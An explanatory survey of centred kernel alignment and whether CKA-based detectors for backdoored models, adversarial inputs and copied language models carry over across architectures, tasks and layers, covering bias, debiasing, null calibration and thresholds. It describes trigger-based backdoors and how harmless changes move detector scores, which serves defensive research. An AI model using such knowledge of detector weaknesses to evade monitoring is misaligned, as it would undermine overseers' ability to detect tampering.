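# Centred kernel alignment as a detection tool: does it carry over to other architectures, tasks and layers?

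## What CKA measures and how a score becomes a detector

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two neural network layers arrange the same inputs. A score of 1 means that the inputs stand in the same relations to one another in both layers, apart from a difference in overall scale. A score of 0 means that nothing in one layer varies with anything in the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for studying what networks learn. In its simplest form, CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, a statistic that dates from the 1970s.

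Researchers have since used this descriptive measure to look for backdoors (hidden behaviours, planted in training, that appear only when an input contains a trigger), inputs altered by an attacker, and language models copied from another developer's. The supporting experiments often cover one layer of a few networks. Whether such a detector still works on another architecture, task or layer depends partly on what the score measures, which one can work out by hand, and partly on how one defines "works".

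### From activations to a score

A neural network passes an input through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each neuron produces one number for a given input, called its activation. To compare layers from two networks, we run the same list of inputs, called the probe set, through both and write each layer's activations as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. These matrices, X and Y, are the layers' representations of the probe set. Each row must correspond to the same input in both matrices, such as the same photograph or sentence, but the columns need not match. The layers may have different widths, and even if the widths are equal, the fortieth neuron of one network has no particular relation to the fortieth neuron of the other, because training starts from random weights.

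CKA avoids the problem of pairing neurons by comparing inputs with one another inside each layer, then comparing the layers. The dot product of two rows of X is large and positive when the layer responds to those two inputs in the same way. The Gram matrix K = XXᵀ contains this dot product for every pair of inputs, and L = YYᵀ does the same for the other layer. With 200 probe inputs, both matrices are 200 by 200, whether the layers have 64 neurons or 4,096. The neuron dimension drops out before the layers are compared, which Verma singles out as the central idea in *Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in Detail*.

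The next step, centring, subtracts each column's mean over the probe set. Without it, a neuron that outputs roughly 5 for every input would make all inputs look alike. The same operation turns the Gram matrix K into HKH, where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ and n is the number of inputs.

One then multiplies the two centred Gram matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. The sum is large if pairs of inputs that lie close together in one layer also do so in the other. Divided by (n − 1)², it is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic from 2005 that tests whether two sets of variables are independent:

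$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

HSIC has no fixed upper limit, and doubling every activation in one layer quadruples it. The last step therefore divides by the geometric mean of each layer's overlap with itself. Write K′ = HKH and L′ = HLH for the centred Gram matrices. The factor (n − 1)² cancels, which leaves

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K'L')}{\lVert K'\rVert_F\,\lVert L'\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

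The form on the right, called linear CKA, holds for centred X and Y when the dot product measures similarity between inputs. The symbol ‖·‖ with subscript F means the square root of the sum of squared entries. Other similarity measures can replace the dot product, but Kornblith and colleagues found that a common alternative gave much the same results in most of their experiments, and they made the linear version their default. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices.

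Three inputs and two layers of one neuron each are enough for an example. Suppose the first neuron outputs 4, 5 and 6, and the second 0, 0 and 3. The means are 5 and 1, so the centred activations are (−1, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, 2). Their Gram matrices are

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\0&0&0\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-2\\1&1&-2\\-2&-2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying K and L entry by entry and adding the products gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9. The squared entries of K sum to 4 and those of L to 36, so the norms are 2 and 6, and CKA = 9/(2 × 6) = 0.75. The correlation between the two neurons is 0.87, and its square is 0.75. For single neurons CKA is always the squared correlation, so flipping the sign of one neuron doesn't change it. Without centring, the score would have been 0.47.

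With many neurons, CKA still uses squared correlations but weights them. A layer's principal components are the uncorrelated directions along which its activations vary. The numerator of CKA adds up the squared correlation between every component of one layer and every component of the other, each weighted by the product of the two variances. A few high-variance directions can therefore determine the score. In the last pooled layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks shared about ten dimensions, one for each class. A difference confined to low-variance directions barely changes the score, even if it matters a lot to what the network does.

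### What leaves the score unchanged

Rotating or reflecting a representation does not change the dot products between the inputs' activations, so CKA stays the same. Reordering the neurons is a special case of this. Multiplying all activations by a positive constant does not change CKA either, because the constant cancels in the normalisation.

Kornblith and colleagues deliberately made CKA sensitive to invertible linear transformations that stretch some directions and shrink others. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the family of measures then in use, is invariant to all invertible linear transformations. One reason to ignore such stretching is that the next layer's weights could undo it exactly. But they proved that a measure with CCA's invariance cannot distinguish between any two full-rank representations whose width is at least the number of probe examples, which makes it useless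 for layers that wide. CKA avoids this problem, but it responds to stretching that need not alter the network's output.

CKA can compare a layer of 64 neurons with a layer of 4,096 and give a well-defined number. Some later authors have inferred much more than this. In *Lie Detector*, a backdoor detection study, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) write that CKA "is architecture independent because it doesn't change when certain transformations are applied". Lu and colleagues report more cautiously that researchers often prefer CKA for its robustness across architectures and tasks.

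CKA's invariance to rotation and overall scaling does not make it independent of architecture, because two architectures seldom differ only in those ways. They also differ in how many neurons carry the same signal and in how strongly each signal varies, and CKA depends on both. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two representations can be equivalent in a weaker sense without scoring 1 on raw linear CKA, since scaling or duplicating features changes the weight of each direction and redundant features can add new directions. For example, suppose one layer has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, and a second layer has the same two neurons plus nine more copies of the first. The second layer holds the same information, but its Gram matrix gives the first direction ten times the weight of the other, so CKA between the two layers is 11/(√2 × √101), or 0.77. A score of 0.77 can therefore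 reflect damage in one pair of networks and only redundancy in another. The ordinary estimate of CKA is also biased upwards when there are few inputs and the layers are wide.

### The 2019 experiments

The belief that CKA carries over between architectures goes back to the founding paper by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the layer at the same position. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 1.4% to 15.1% for the variants of CCA, and 22.2% for plain HSIC, which omits CKA's final division.

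The paper that introduced CKA also reports the same test on Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, trained to translate English into German. With this change of architecture and task, linear CKA lost its lead. Its accuracy ranged from 73.6% to 95.6%, depending on where in each sublayer the activations were read, while one version of CCA scored between 87.8% and 95.3% at the same points.

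For comparisons between different architectures, the paper gives heat maps but no accuracy figures, understandably, since a ten-layer network and a fourteen-layer one have no agreed pairing of layers to score against. The maps compare convolutional networks with and without residual connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output). According to the paper, they show a sensible correspondence, with the extra layers of deeper networks falling between the layers of shallower ones, while the rival measures show none. The conclusion describes correspondences "across entirely different architectures", which is somewhat broader than the experiments support, because the networks without residual connections all derive from a single design and all the images come from CIFAR-10.

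A detector with a fixed cutoff also works only if a given CKA score means the same thing across networks, which the layer-matching test does not examine. The test requires only that the correct layer score higher than the other layers of the same network, whether the winning score is 0.95 or 0.40. Other results in the same paper suggest that a score does not have a fixed meaning. As Kornblith and colleagues widened their networks, CKA between separately trained copies rose towards 1, sooner in early layers than in late ones. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes, resembled each other in early layers but not in later ones. None of these networks was faulty, yet a detector with a fixed cutoff would have treated some of them differently from others.

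### Four ways to build a detector

Anyone who builds a detector has to choose what to compare and whether a high or low score counts as suspicious. Published designs fall into four groups, and they differ on the second choice.

Comparing two models on ordinary inputs is suited to checking whether one was derived from the other. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) takes a high CKA score between a suspect language model and its possible source as the sign of copying.

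A low CKA score between two models on suspect inputs can also be a warning sign. Wang and colleagues imagine a customer who pays two independent providers to train a model for the same task. If one provider has planted a backdoor, the two models should agree on normal images but differ on images that contain the trigger. The customer does not know the trigger, so the method searches for a small patch that lowers CKA between the two models while pushing the suspect model towards an attacker's target output. CKA guides only the search; the method flags a model if a little further training on clean data cuts the patch's success rate by more than 20 percentage points.

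Using CKA to compare checkpoints of one model from different points in its training shows how much its representations have changed. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, applied this to CLIP, a model that links images with text and can classify images it has had no specific training on. Further training on a narrow task tends to erode that ability. Xia computed CKA between the model before and after this training on about 200 unlabelled images from the new task, averaged the scores over the model's twelve blocks, and treated a low average as a warning of forgetting.

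The last design compares the layers of a single model with each other. Here a high score is often a bad sign. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a network up to eight times and found that more than half of the deepest network had come to resemble its final layer. Its accuracy was 91.3%, against 93.9% for the shallow original. *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys* (2023) likewise associates high similarity between different layers with poor accuracy on unfamiliar data. In *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers*, Lemarchant, Li and colleagues (2023) measured CKA between all pairs of layers on clean images and on small batches of attacked images. They then added up the absolute differences, so both increases and decreases in similarity counted. Because CKA describes a set of inputs, they needed batches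 of at least four, and a detector of this kind cannot be used on a single image.

Similarity between layers is also the hardest of these signals to interpret. Residual networks show a regular grid of high and low values that comes from their architecture and does not indicate a fault. High similarity also does not prove that a layer is idle. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) reports three comparisons in which removing high-CKA blocks, which looked redundant, harmed language models more than removing low-CKA blocks. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 55.7, 32.1 and 49.9 after removing high-CKA blocks, and 26.9, 25.7 and 34.8 after removing low-CKA blocks.

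### Thresholds, errors and three meanings of transfer

A detector turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of real cases, such as backdoored models, that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Moving the threshold to raise the first rate also raises the second. Even with a low false positive rate, most alarms can be false when real cases are rare. If 10 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, and a detector catches all 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, only about one in six flagged models has a backdoor.

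Choosing a threshold requires its own data. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), which does not use CKA, describes a monitor for detecting checkpoints at which a language model has begun to misbehave broadly after narrow training. The researchers set the threshold using only calibration runs. They fitted the monitor on two random seeds, predicted the third, and chose a cutoff of 6% because 5% scored almost identically but missed more cases. They then evaluated performance on new datasets separately.

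That separation is useful for CKA too, because "the detector transfers" can mean three different things. It may mean that scores in the new setting still rank real cases closer to the alarm end than harmless ones. It may mean that the old threshold still gives acceptable error rates. Or it may mean only that the method works again after refitting, with a new threshold and perhaps a new layer or probe set.

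A CKA threshold that works for one model and layer can fail for another, even if clean models always score higher than their backdoored versions. Wang and colleagues list CKA values at four layers for clean and backdoored versions of two models, ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and CLIP. The clean value is higher at every layer in both models. At the first layer of ResNet-18, the clean and backdoored values are 0.974 and 0.945, so a cutoff of 0.96 would separate them. But the same cutoff would misclassify every other clean value in the list as backdoored, including the 0.891 for CLIP at its first layer. At the fourth layer, the clean and backdoored values are 0.872 and 0.427 in ResNet-18 and 0.795 and 0.314 in CLIP, so a cutoff of 0.65 would separate both pairs. However, these are single values from two models, with no indication of spread, so they cannot establish an error rate.

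Xia's results show the same pattern. Across 48 training runs, CKA closely ranked the models by how much general ability they kept, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would be identical order). On two further tasks not used in the original analysis, the correlation was 0.95. This is good evidence that the ranking holds within CLIP, but it does not give a safe level of CKA. Full retraining on pet photographs produced an average score of 0.676, and the models kept 21.8% of their original accuracy on CIFAR-100. On traffic signs the score was higher, 0.711, but the models kept only 7.0%. If someone had decided after the first experiment to flag scores below 0.70, they would have missed the greater loss in the second. Each score was also computed on images from its own task, so the probe set changed along with the training.

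Work on other detectors shows how large the gap can be. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tests a score, computed from a language model's activations, that is meant to pick out texts that violate a rule. The researchers built the score from several collections of examples and applied it to one they had held out. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random violation above a random harmless text, averaged 0.728, compared with 0.849 when it was calibrated on the held-out collection itself and 0.5 for guessing. But when they fixed one threshold across domains, meant to catch 95% of violations, the false positive rate rose to between 77% and 94%. When they held out all the safety data or all the compliance data, even the ranking fell to chance. *REDE* (2026), a study of cancer biomarkers, describes how a fixed threshold can fail while the ranking still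 works. A new laboratory platform or patient group can shift all the scores together, which preserves their order but can put both classes on the same side of the threshold.

Refitting is the natural remedy, but it supports only the weakest of the three claims, because the old numbers do not carry over. *Beyond Agreement* (2026), which ranks candidate terms for biomedical databases, recommends checking thresholds on data from the new domain but warns that a small calibration set does not always restore a useful setting. For CKA, refitting is difficult mainly because some of the models it needs are hard to get. Harmless models of a new architecture are easy to collect and are enough to set a false positive rate. Measuring the true positive rate requires backdoored or copied models of that architecture. The detector's user will usually have to make these, and they can represent only the attacks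 that the user has thought of.

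## Theory and simulation: what moves the score besides a real difference

Knowing which harmless properties of a network change its CKA score, and by how much, would make it easier to refit a detector for each new network. Several of these effects follow from the formula for CKA. Others appear in simulations, where researchers construct the data and therefore know whether two representations have anything in common. Some effects lower the score between layers that do the same job, and others raise it between layers that share nothing.

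### Shifting part of the data

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) copied a representation and moved some of the copied points a long way in one direction. Their main theorem gives the CKA score between the original and the altered copy when the move is very large.

Let X be the original representation, centred so that its points average to zero. A subset S of the points stays where it is, and ρ is the share of points in S. Every other point moves a distance c in the same direction. As c grows without limit, linear CKA between the two versions approaches

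$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\cdot\;\frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[x]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\big[\lVert x\rVert^2\big]}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)}$$

The result is simple because a very large shift outweighs all other variation in the copied layer. In the limit, inputs differ in the copy only by whether they were shifted, and CKA measures how much of the original layer's variation follows the same split. The direction of the shift doesn't affect the result.

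The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) depends only on how many points stay put. It equals 1 when half of them do and approaches 0 when few do. The fraction in the middle compares two squared distances from the centre of the data: the distance of the mean of S, and the average over all points. If S is a random sample, its mean lies near the centre and the fraction is close to 0. The fraction is larger if S forms a cluster of its own, such as all the images of one class. PR(X) is the participation ratio,

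$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. It measures a layer's effective dimension, meaning how many directions carry most of the variance. If 25 directions have equal variance and the others have none, it is 25. If one direction dominates, it is close to 1, however many neurons the layer has.

If 10% of the points do not move, the fraction in the middle is 0.2, and the effective dimension is 25, the limit is (0.1/0.9) × 0.2 × 5, or about 0.11. All distances within the moved group and within the unmoved group are unchanged, yet the score suggests that the two layers have very little in common.

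The shift has to be large to come near this limit. Suppose the 25 directions have equal variance and the points move in a direction that the original layer does not use. A shift as long as the typical distance of a point from the centre lowers CKA only to 0.92. Shifts two, four and ten times as long lower it to 0.56, 0.24 and 0.13 respectively.

Even a huge shift in the activations can leave the network's output unchanged. The next layer multiplies the activations by its weights, and if those weights are orthogonal to the direction of the shift, the shift doesn't change the result. Davari and colleagues also changed CKA in trained networks while keeping the networks' behaviour almost the same.

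The theorem still holds when S is a single point. After centring, moving all points but one is the same as moving that one point the other way, so this case describes an outlier. The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) becomes 1/(n − 1). With 200 probe inputs, an effective dimension of 25 and a point at the average squared distance from the centre, the limit is 5/199, or 0.025. One input with extreme activations can therefore bring the score close to zero for two layers that agree on the other 199.

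Outliers can also raise the score. If the same few inputs lie far out in both layers, they dominate both Gram matrices, however the remaining inputs are arranged. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced high CKA among the late layers of very large networks to a few such inputs.

Another corollary applies when a flat boundary separates S from the other points, as often happens in the last layers of a classifier. Shifting the other points parallel to the boundary leaves the margin unchanged, and a linear classifier that uses the boundary makes the same decisions, but CKA still falls to the limit in the theorem. A detector that treats low CKA as a sign of tampering would therefore flag a shift that changes none of these decisions.

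### Added noise and stretched features

Activity unrelated to the task can lower the score just as much. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) needed a similarity penalty to train networks that solve a task differently from a reference network. They realised that CKA was unsuitable because training could satisfy the penalty by keeping the old solution and adding irrelevant activity.

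Their calculation compares a representation X, whose signal has k dimensions, with a representation Y, which contains the same signal, rotated, and strong random noise in many other neurons. With enough noise, each input in Y resembles only itself, so the Gram matrix of Y is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. CKA is then at most of the order of √(k/n) for n inputs. With a five-dimensional signal, this is 0.16 for 200 inputs and 0.02 for 10,000. A linear regression from Y to X would still recover X perfectly.

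Differences in training can stretch a layer's features in ways that a later layer can undo, and this stretching also changes the CKA score. The clearest case is a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input into a few features and reconstructs it from them with a linear output layer.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove that in an idealised form of gradient descent, the random starting weights determine the stretching. Two runs almost surely end with a CKA below 1, and more training data does not bring it closer to 1. In their simulations without a penalty on the weights, none of 48 pairs of runs came within 0.01 of full agreement at any finite sample size, nor did any of 500 pairs in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples upwards. A routine training setting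 can therefore determine whether two equally good models pass a CKA criterion, though the pairs that failed may still have had high scores, because a tolerance of 0.01 is strict.

The same researchers studied two training objectives that both place related inputs close together. In a small theoretical model with enough data, learners trained on the two objectives rank all distances between inputs in the same order, but one compresses long distances relative to short ones, which keeps CKA below 1. This compression seems to matter little in large networks. Across 136 pairs of pretrained vision and language models, after a straight-line fit between the two sets of squared distances, a distortion of this kind explained almost none of the remaining disagreement.

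### How unrelated layers can score near 1

With few inputs and wide layers, the score is too high instead. If two representations of n inputs, each with d neurons, are filled with independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, they are unrelated and should score near 0.

Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is the dot product of an input's activations with themselves, a sum of d squares that comes to about d. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of d products of unrelated numbers, so it averages zero and has a typical size of √d. When d is much larger than n, the diagonals dominate both matrices. The diagonals match because an input's dot product with itself is large in every layer, and this match raises the CKA score.

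The approximate score follows from adding up the entries. In the numerator, the diagonals contribute n × d², while the off-diagonal products cancel on average. In the denominator, the squared entries of either matrix add up to about nd² from the diagonal and n²d from everything else. Centring changes little, and this leaves

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{d+n}$$

For 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons, the predicted score for unrelated random data is 8,192/8,392, or 0.976. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated this case in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* and also obtained 0.976. They used 200 inputs, as does REEF, the method for tracing copied language models. At this width, it would take roughly 74,000 inputs to bring the score below 0.1.

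Two layers may also differ in width. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) approximates the score with a formula from earlier statistical work. The formula amounts to the geometric mean of the two layers' separate values, with n + 1 in place of n. For 200 inputs, two random layers of 4,096 neurons score about 0.95. Narrowing one of them to 64 neurons, a change in architecture alone, halves the score to about 0.48.

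The bias also shrinks real differences in score. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that for a fixed number of inputs, the CKA of two Gaussian representations tends to 1 as width grows, even if they share only part of their signal. If s is the score that unlimited inputs would give, an approximation like the one above puts the measured score at about (s + d/n)/(1 + d/n). With 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons, representations with s = 0 score 0.976 and those with s = 0.25 score 0.982, so a threshold separating them would have to fall between those two values. Noise in one layer lowers CKA, as Qian and Pehlevan found, but noise in both layers raises it, because both Gram matrices then resemble the identity matrix and therefore each other.

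### Effective dimension matters more than width

Unlike independent random numbers, the activations of a trained network are correlated, because many neurons respond to the same features of the input. A layer with thousands of neurons may therefore have an effective dimension of only a few dozen. If it is 20, substituting 20 for d gives a chance score of about 20/220, or 0.09, with 200 inputs. The figure of 0.976 is correct for the data that Tang and colleagues simulated, but it greatly overstates the bias in such a layer.

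One can check this shortcut against an exact result. Shi and colleagues consider two fixed representations, A and B, and shuffle the inputs of one of them so that its rows no longer correspond to those of the other. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1}$$

The formula, which statisticians already knew for the RV coefficient, does not assume any particular distribution of activations. Two layers with a participation ratio of 20 score 20/199, or 0.10. This differs slightly from 0.09 because the exact formula uses the participation ratio measured on the 200 probe inputs, whereas the shortcut uses the value for unlimited inputs. If the unlimited value is 20 and the data are Gaussian, the value for 200 inputs is about 18, and 18/199 is 0.09. In the simulation with 8,192 neurons, the value for 200 inputs would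 be about 194.3, close to the maximum of 199, and 194.3/199 is 0.976.

A layer dominated by one extreme input has an effective dimension of 1. When it is compared with a layer of effective dimension 25, the formula gives a chance score of √25/199, or 0.025. This equals the limit that Davari and colleagues' theorem gives for an outlier at average distance, so shuffling the inputs would not lower the score any further.

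Width still has some influence in practice. Gröger and colleagues took two families of image models, each varying only in width, and compared the models within each family on the same 1,024 images. The chance score, measured on shuffled inputs, rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88). Wider layers presumably have a somewhat higher effective dimension. Effective dimension also varies between the layers of one network, so it has to be measured at the layer the detector uses, on the detector's own probe set.

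### The debiased estimator

Because the bias comes from the diagonals, one can remove it by leaving them out. Let K̃ and L̃ be the two Gram matrices with every diagonal entry set to zero, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the sums of their i-th rows. The unbiased estimator of HSIC is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)-\frac{2\sum_i a_i b_i}{n-2}+\frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)\left(\sum_i b_i\right)}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right]$$

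The term tr(K̃L̃) is the same sum of entry-by-entry products as before, but without the diagonal entries. The other two terms do the centring, and their divisors account for the missing entries. Debiased CKA uses the full expression in both the numerator and the denominator of CKA. Tang and colleagues found that debiasing reduced the score from 0.976 to 0.001 on the simulated layers with 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons.

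Debiased CKA can be slightly negative, which means less agreement than chance would produce on average. Shi and colleagues prove that its average over all shuffles is exactly zero, whatever the effective dimensions, and that its standard deviation for n inputs is √(2/(n(n − 3))). For 200 inputs the standard deviation is 0.007, so even a small probe set gives a fairly precise zero point.

Murphy and colleagues recount that statisticians proposed removing the diagonal from the RV coefficient in 2008, after noticing the same inflation in biological data with many more variables than samples. The unbiased estimator of HSIC was published in 2007, followed in 2014 by a form that is easier to compute reliably. Kornblith and colleagues adopted the 2014 form in an updated version of the paper that introduced CKA, but Murphy and colleagues note that researchers kept publishing results with the biased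 version.

Their experiments show that the bias can create a pattern as well as an offset. They compared two image-recognition networks with recordings of people's brains looking at the same pictures. With ordinary CKA, the score rose over the layers of both networks, but it rose in much the same way after they shuffled the brain data so that each picture was paired with the response to another one. The rise was therefore not evidence about the brain. Debiased CKA gave about zero for shuffled data. For brain scans in the correct order it gave small positive scores, and only these reproduced the known result that early visual areas correspond best to early layers. For magnetic recordings of brain activity it showed no alignment. Using ordinary CKA to choose a detector's layer on data like these would mean choosing it by the sizes of the matrices.

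### Searching over many layers

Researchers often do not know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare all pairs of layers and report the best match. This raises the reported score by chance, because the highest of many scores tends to be higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues prove that for unrelated networks, the expected maximum exceeds the average chance score by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where M is the number of layer pairs (1,024 for two 32-layer networks) and σ describes how widely the chance scores vary. In their simulation with random layers, the best-match score rose steadily as they increased the number of layers per network from 2 to 128.

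With 200 inputs, chance scores for debiased CKA have a standard deviation of 0.007, so the highest of 1,024 independent, normally distributed scores would be roughly 0.02, or about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. Neighbouring layers are similar, which reduces the effective number of comparisons, but chance scores can also have a longer upper tail than the normal distribution. Searching for the highest score can be more misleading with ordinary CKA, because layer pairs have different chance levels and the search tends to select pairs with high ones.

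Gröger and colleagues correct for both width and depth with a procedure that they call null calibration. One shuffles the inputs of one network, using the same shuffle at all its layers, and recomputes whatever number one intends to report. If that number is the best match over all layer pairs, one must search all layer pairs again after every shuffle. After 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, including the real one. For a 5% error rate, the critical value τ is the 191st of them in ascending order. The calibrated score is

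$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where s is the original score. A score at or below the critical value becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1. If s is 0.60, a critical value of 0.10 gives a calibrated score of 0.56, and a critical value of 0.40 gives 0.33. For unrelated representations, the calibrated score is above zero at most 5% of the time.

The guarantee assumes that all ways of pairing the inputs would be equally likely if the networks were unrelated. Probe sets with several frames from one video, or several versions of one question, violate this assumption, so the inputs must be shuffled within groups or as whole groups. Calibrating every layer pair separately and then taking the maximum also fails, because the search still favours pairs that scored high by chance. Shuffling is fast because it only reorders the rows and columns of the Gram matrices,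 and 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair on an old graphics card.

On synthetic data, the calibrated scores of unrelated layers stayed at zero for all widths and depths tested, and the procedure still detected shared signals. For a single pair of layers, it agreed closely with debiased CKA. Unlike debiased CKA, it also works for other similarity measures, and for summaries such as the maximum, for which nobody has derived a formula.

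### A dispute about converging models

Gröger and colleagues then applied the method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks grow more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence was that similarity between vision and language models increases with the language model's capability.

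The new analysis covered 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between the best CKA match and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For debiased CKA, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. For a local measure, the share of an input's nearest neighbours that both models have in common, it only fell from 0.85 to 0.84. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence that they converge on the overall geometry. Their abstract's phrase "largely disappears" is a little strong for ordinary CKA, given the remaining correlation of 0.45.

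Shi and colleagues accept the chance levels and the result for neighbours but dispute the conclusion about geometry. They argue that when the search over layers is repeated after each shuffle, the best match tends to come from the layers with the highest effective dimension, because these have the highest chance score. Those layers therefore set the critical value, even if the best match before shuffling is in other layers.

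This can reverse a trend. Suppose a small model has a best match of 0.30 and a critical value of 0.05, which gives a calibrated score of 0.26. A larger model has a better match, 0.35, but one layer of high effective dimension raises its critical value to 0.15, so its calibrated score is 0.24. If the analyst had chosen the matching layer in advance, and that layer's own critical value were 0.05, the larger model would have scored 0.32.

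Shi and colleagues tested the idea on four families of language models, each paired with 17 vision models. They measured the trend by the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA match, averaged over the vision models:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
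| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the critical value. But when the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. They could also predict the critical values from the effective dimensions of the separate models, which is good evidence for the mechanism.

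This evidence is not conclusive, however. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. On LLaMA-1, calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, although the researchers had predicted that it would not. The two papers also report different results for debiased CKA, which has no chance level that could grow with effective dimension. Calibration changed the debiased CKA trend by 0.06 or less in the four families, while Gröger and colleagues saw the trend vanish. They correlated scores with capability across all model pairs at once, whereas Shi and colleagues looked at size within each family, so the figures do not directly contradict each other, but nobody has yet explained the difference.

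If a detector uses a layer fixed in advance, its score needs correcting only for that layer's chance level. If it searches for the best layer, the chance level depends on every layer in the network, including those it doesn't select, and will change with the architecture.

### What the corrections can repair

Debiasing removes the offset that comes from wide layers and small probe sets. It only partly corrects for added noise. The noise no longer contributes through the diagonal, but it still adds error to the similarities between different inputs, and enough noise also drives the debiased score to zero. Debiasing does not correct for stretched features, and an outlier or a large shift still dominates the off-diagonal entries.

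Null calibration can also handle a search over layers, but it too compares the score with chance. If an outlier or noise has already lowered the score of two equivalent layers to the chance level, subtracting that level cannot reveal that the layers are equivalent.

Preprocessing can help with outliers. The studies of converging models clip extreme activations and then scale each input's activations to the same length, which limits how far any input can lie from the rest. But the choice of preprocessing can also change the result. At the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, Shi and colleagues found a trend of 0.70 with clipping and scaling, and of −1.00 with scaling alone. A threshold set under one kind of preprocessing therefore can't be assumed to hold under another.

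No correction can remove a true similarity that has a harmless cause. Shuffled inputs show what CKA would be if two networks had nothing in common, but trained networks nearly always have something in common. All 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model scored significantly above chance. Tang and colleagues found debiased scores of 0.61 to 0.80 between pretrained language models with no common ancestor. These scores reflect real similarity in how the models arrange the inputs, probably because they learned from similar data. To tell copying from this kind of resemblance, one has to compare the suspect pair with pairs of independently trained networks.

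## Controlled experiments: does CKA track what a network does?

One can work out from the formula for CKA which changes move the score, but not how often those changes occur in trained networks. Several groups have therefore built sets of networks with known differences, either by training them in different ways or by damaging a layer step by step, and checked whether the score changed along with what the networks could do.

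### Different networks with similar scores

Davari and colleagues trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way. They trained a second copy on the same images with random labels, which it could only memorise, and left a third copy untrained, with random weights. In the early layers, the normal network had high CKA scores with both of the others. This held across five random seeds, whether or not the networks shared their starting weights.

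The filters of these layers (the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image) looked completely different in the three networks. To measure how useful the layers were, Davari and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on each layer's activations to predict the true classes. The accuracy of this classifier, called a linear probe (unrelated to the probe set), differed between the three networks despite the high CKA scores.

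The bias from small probe sets cannot explain this, because the experiment used the unbiased estimator of HSIC. More likely, an early layer does not much change how the images are arranged. Even random filters roughly preserve which images resemble each other in colour and brightness, so all three networks would keep a similar arrangement from the pixels. If so, a CKA score at an early layer depends more on the probe images than on the training.

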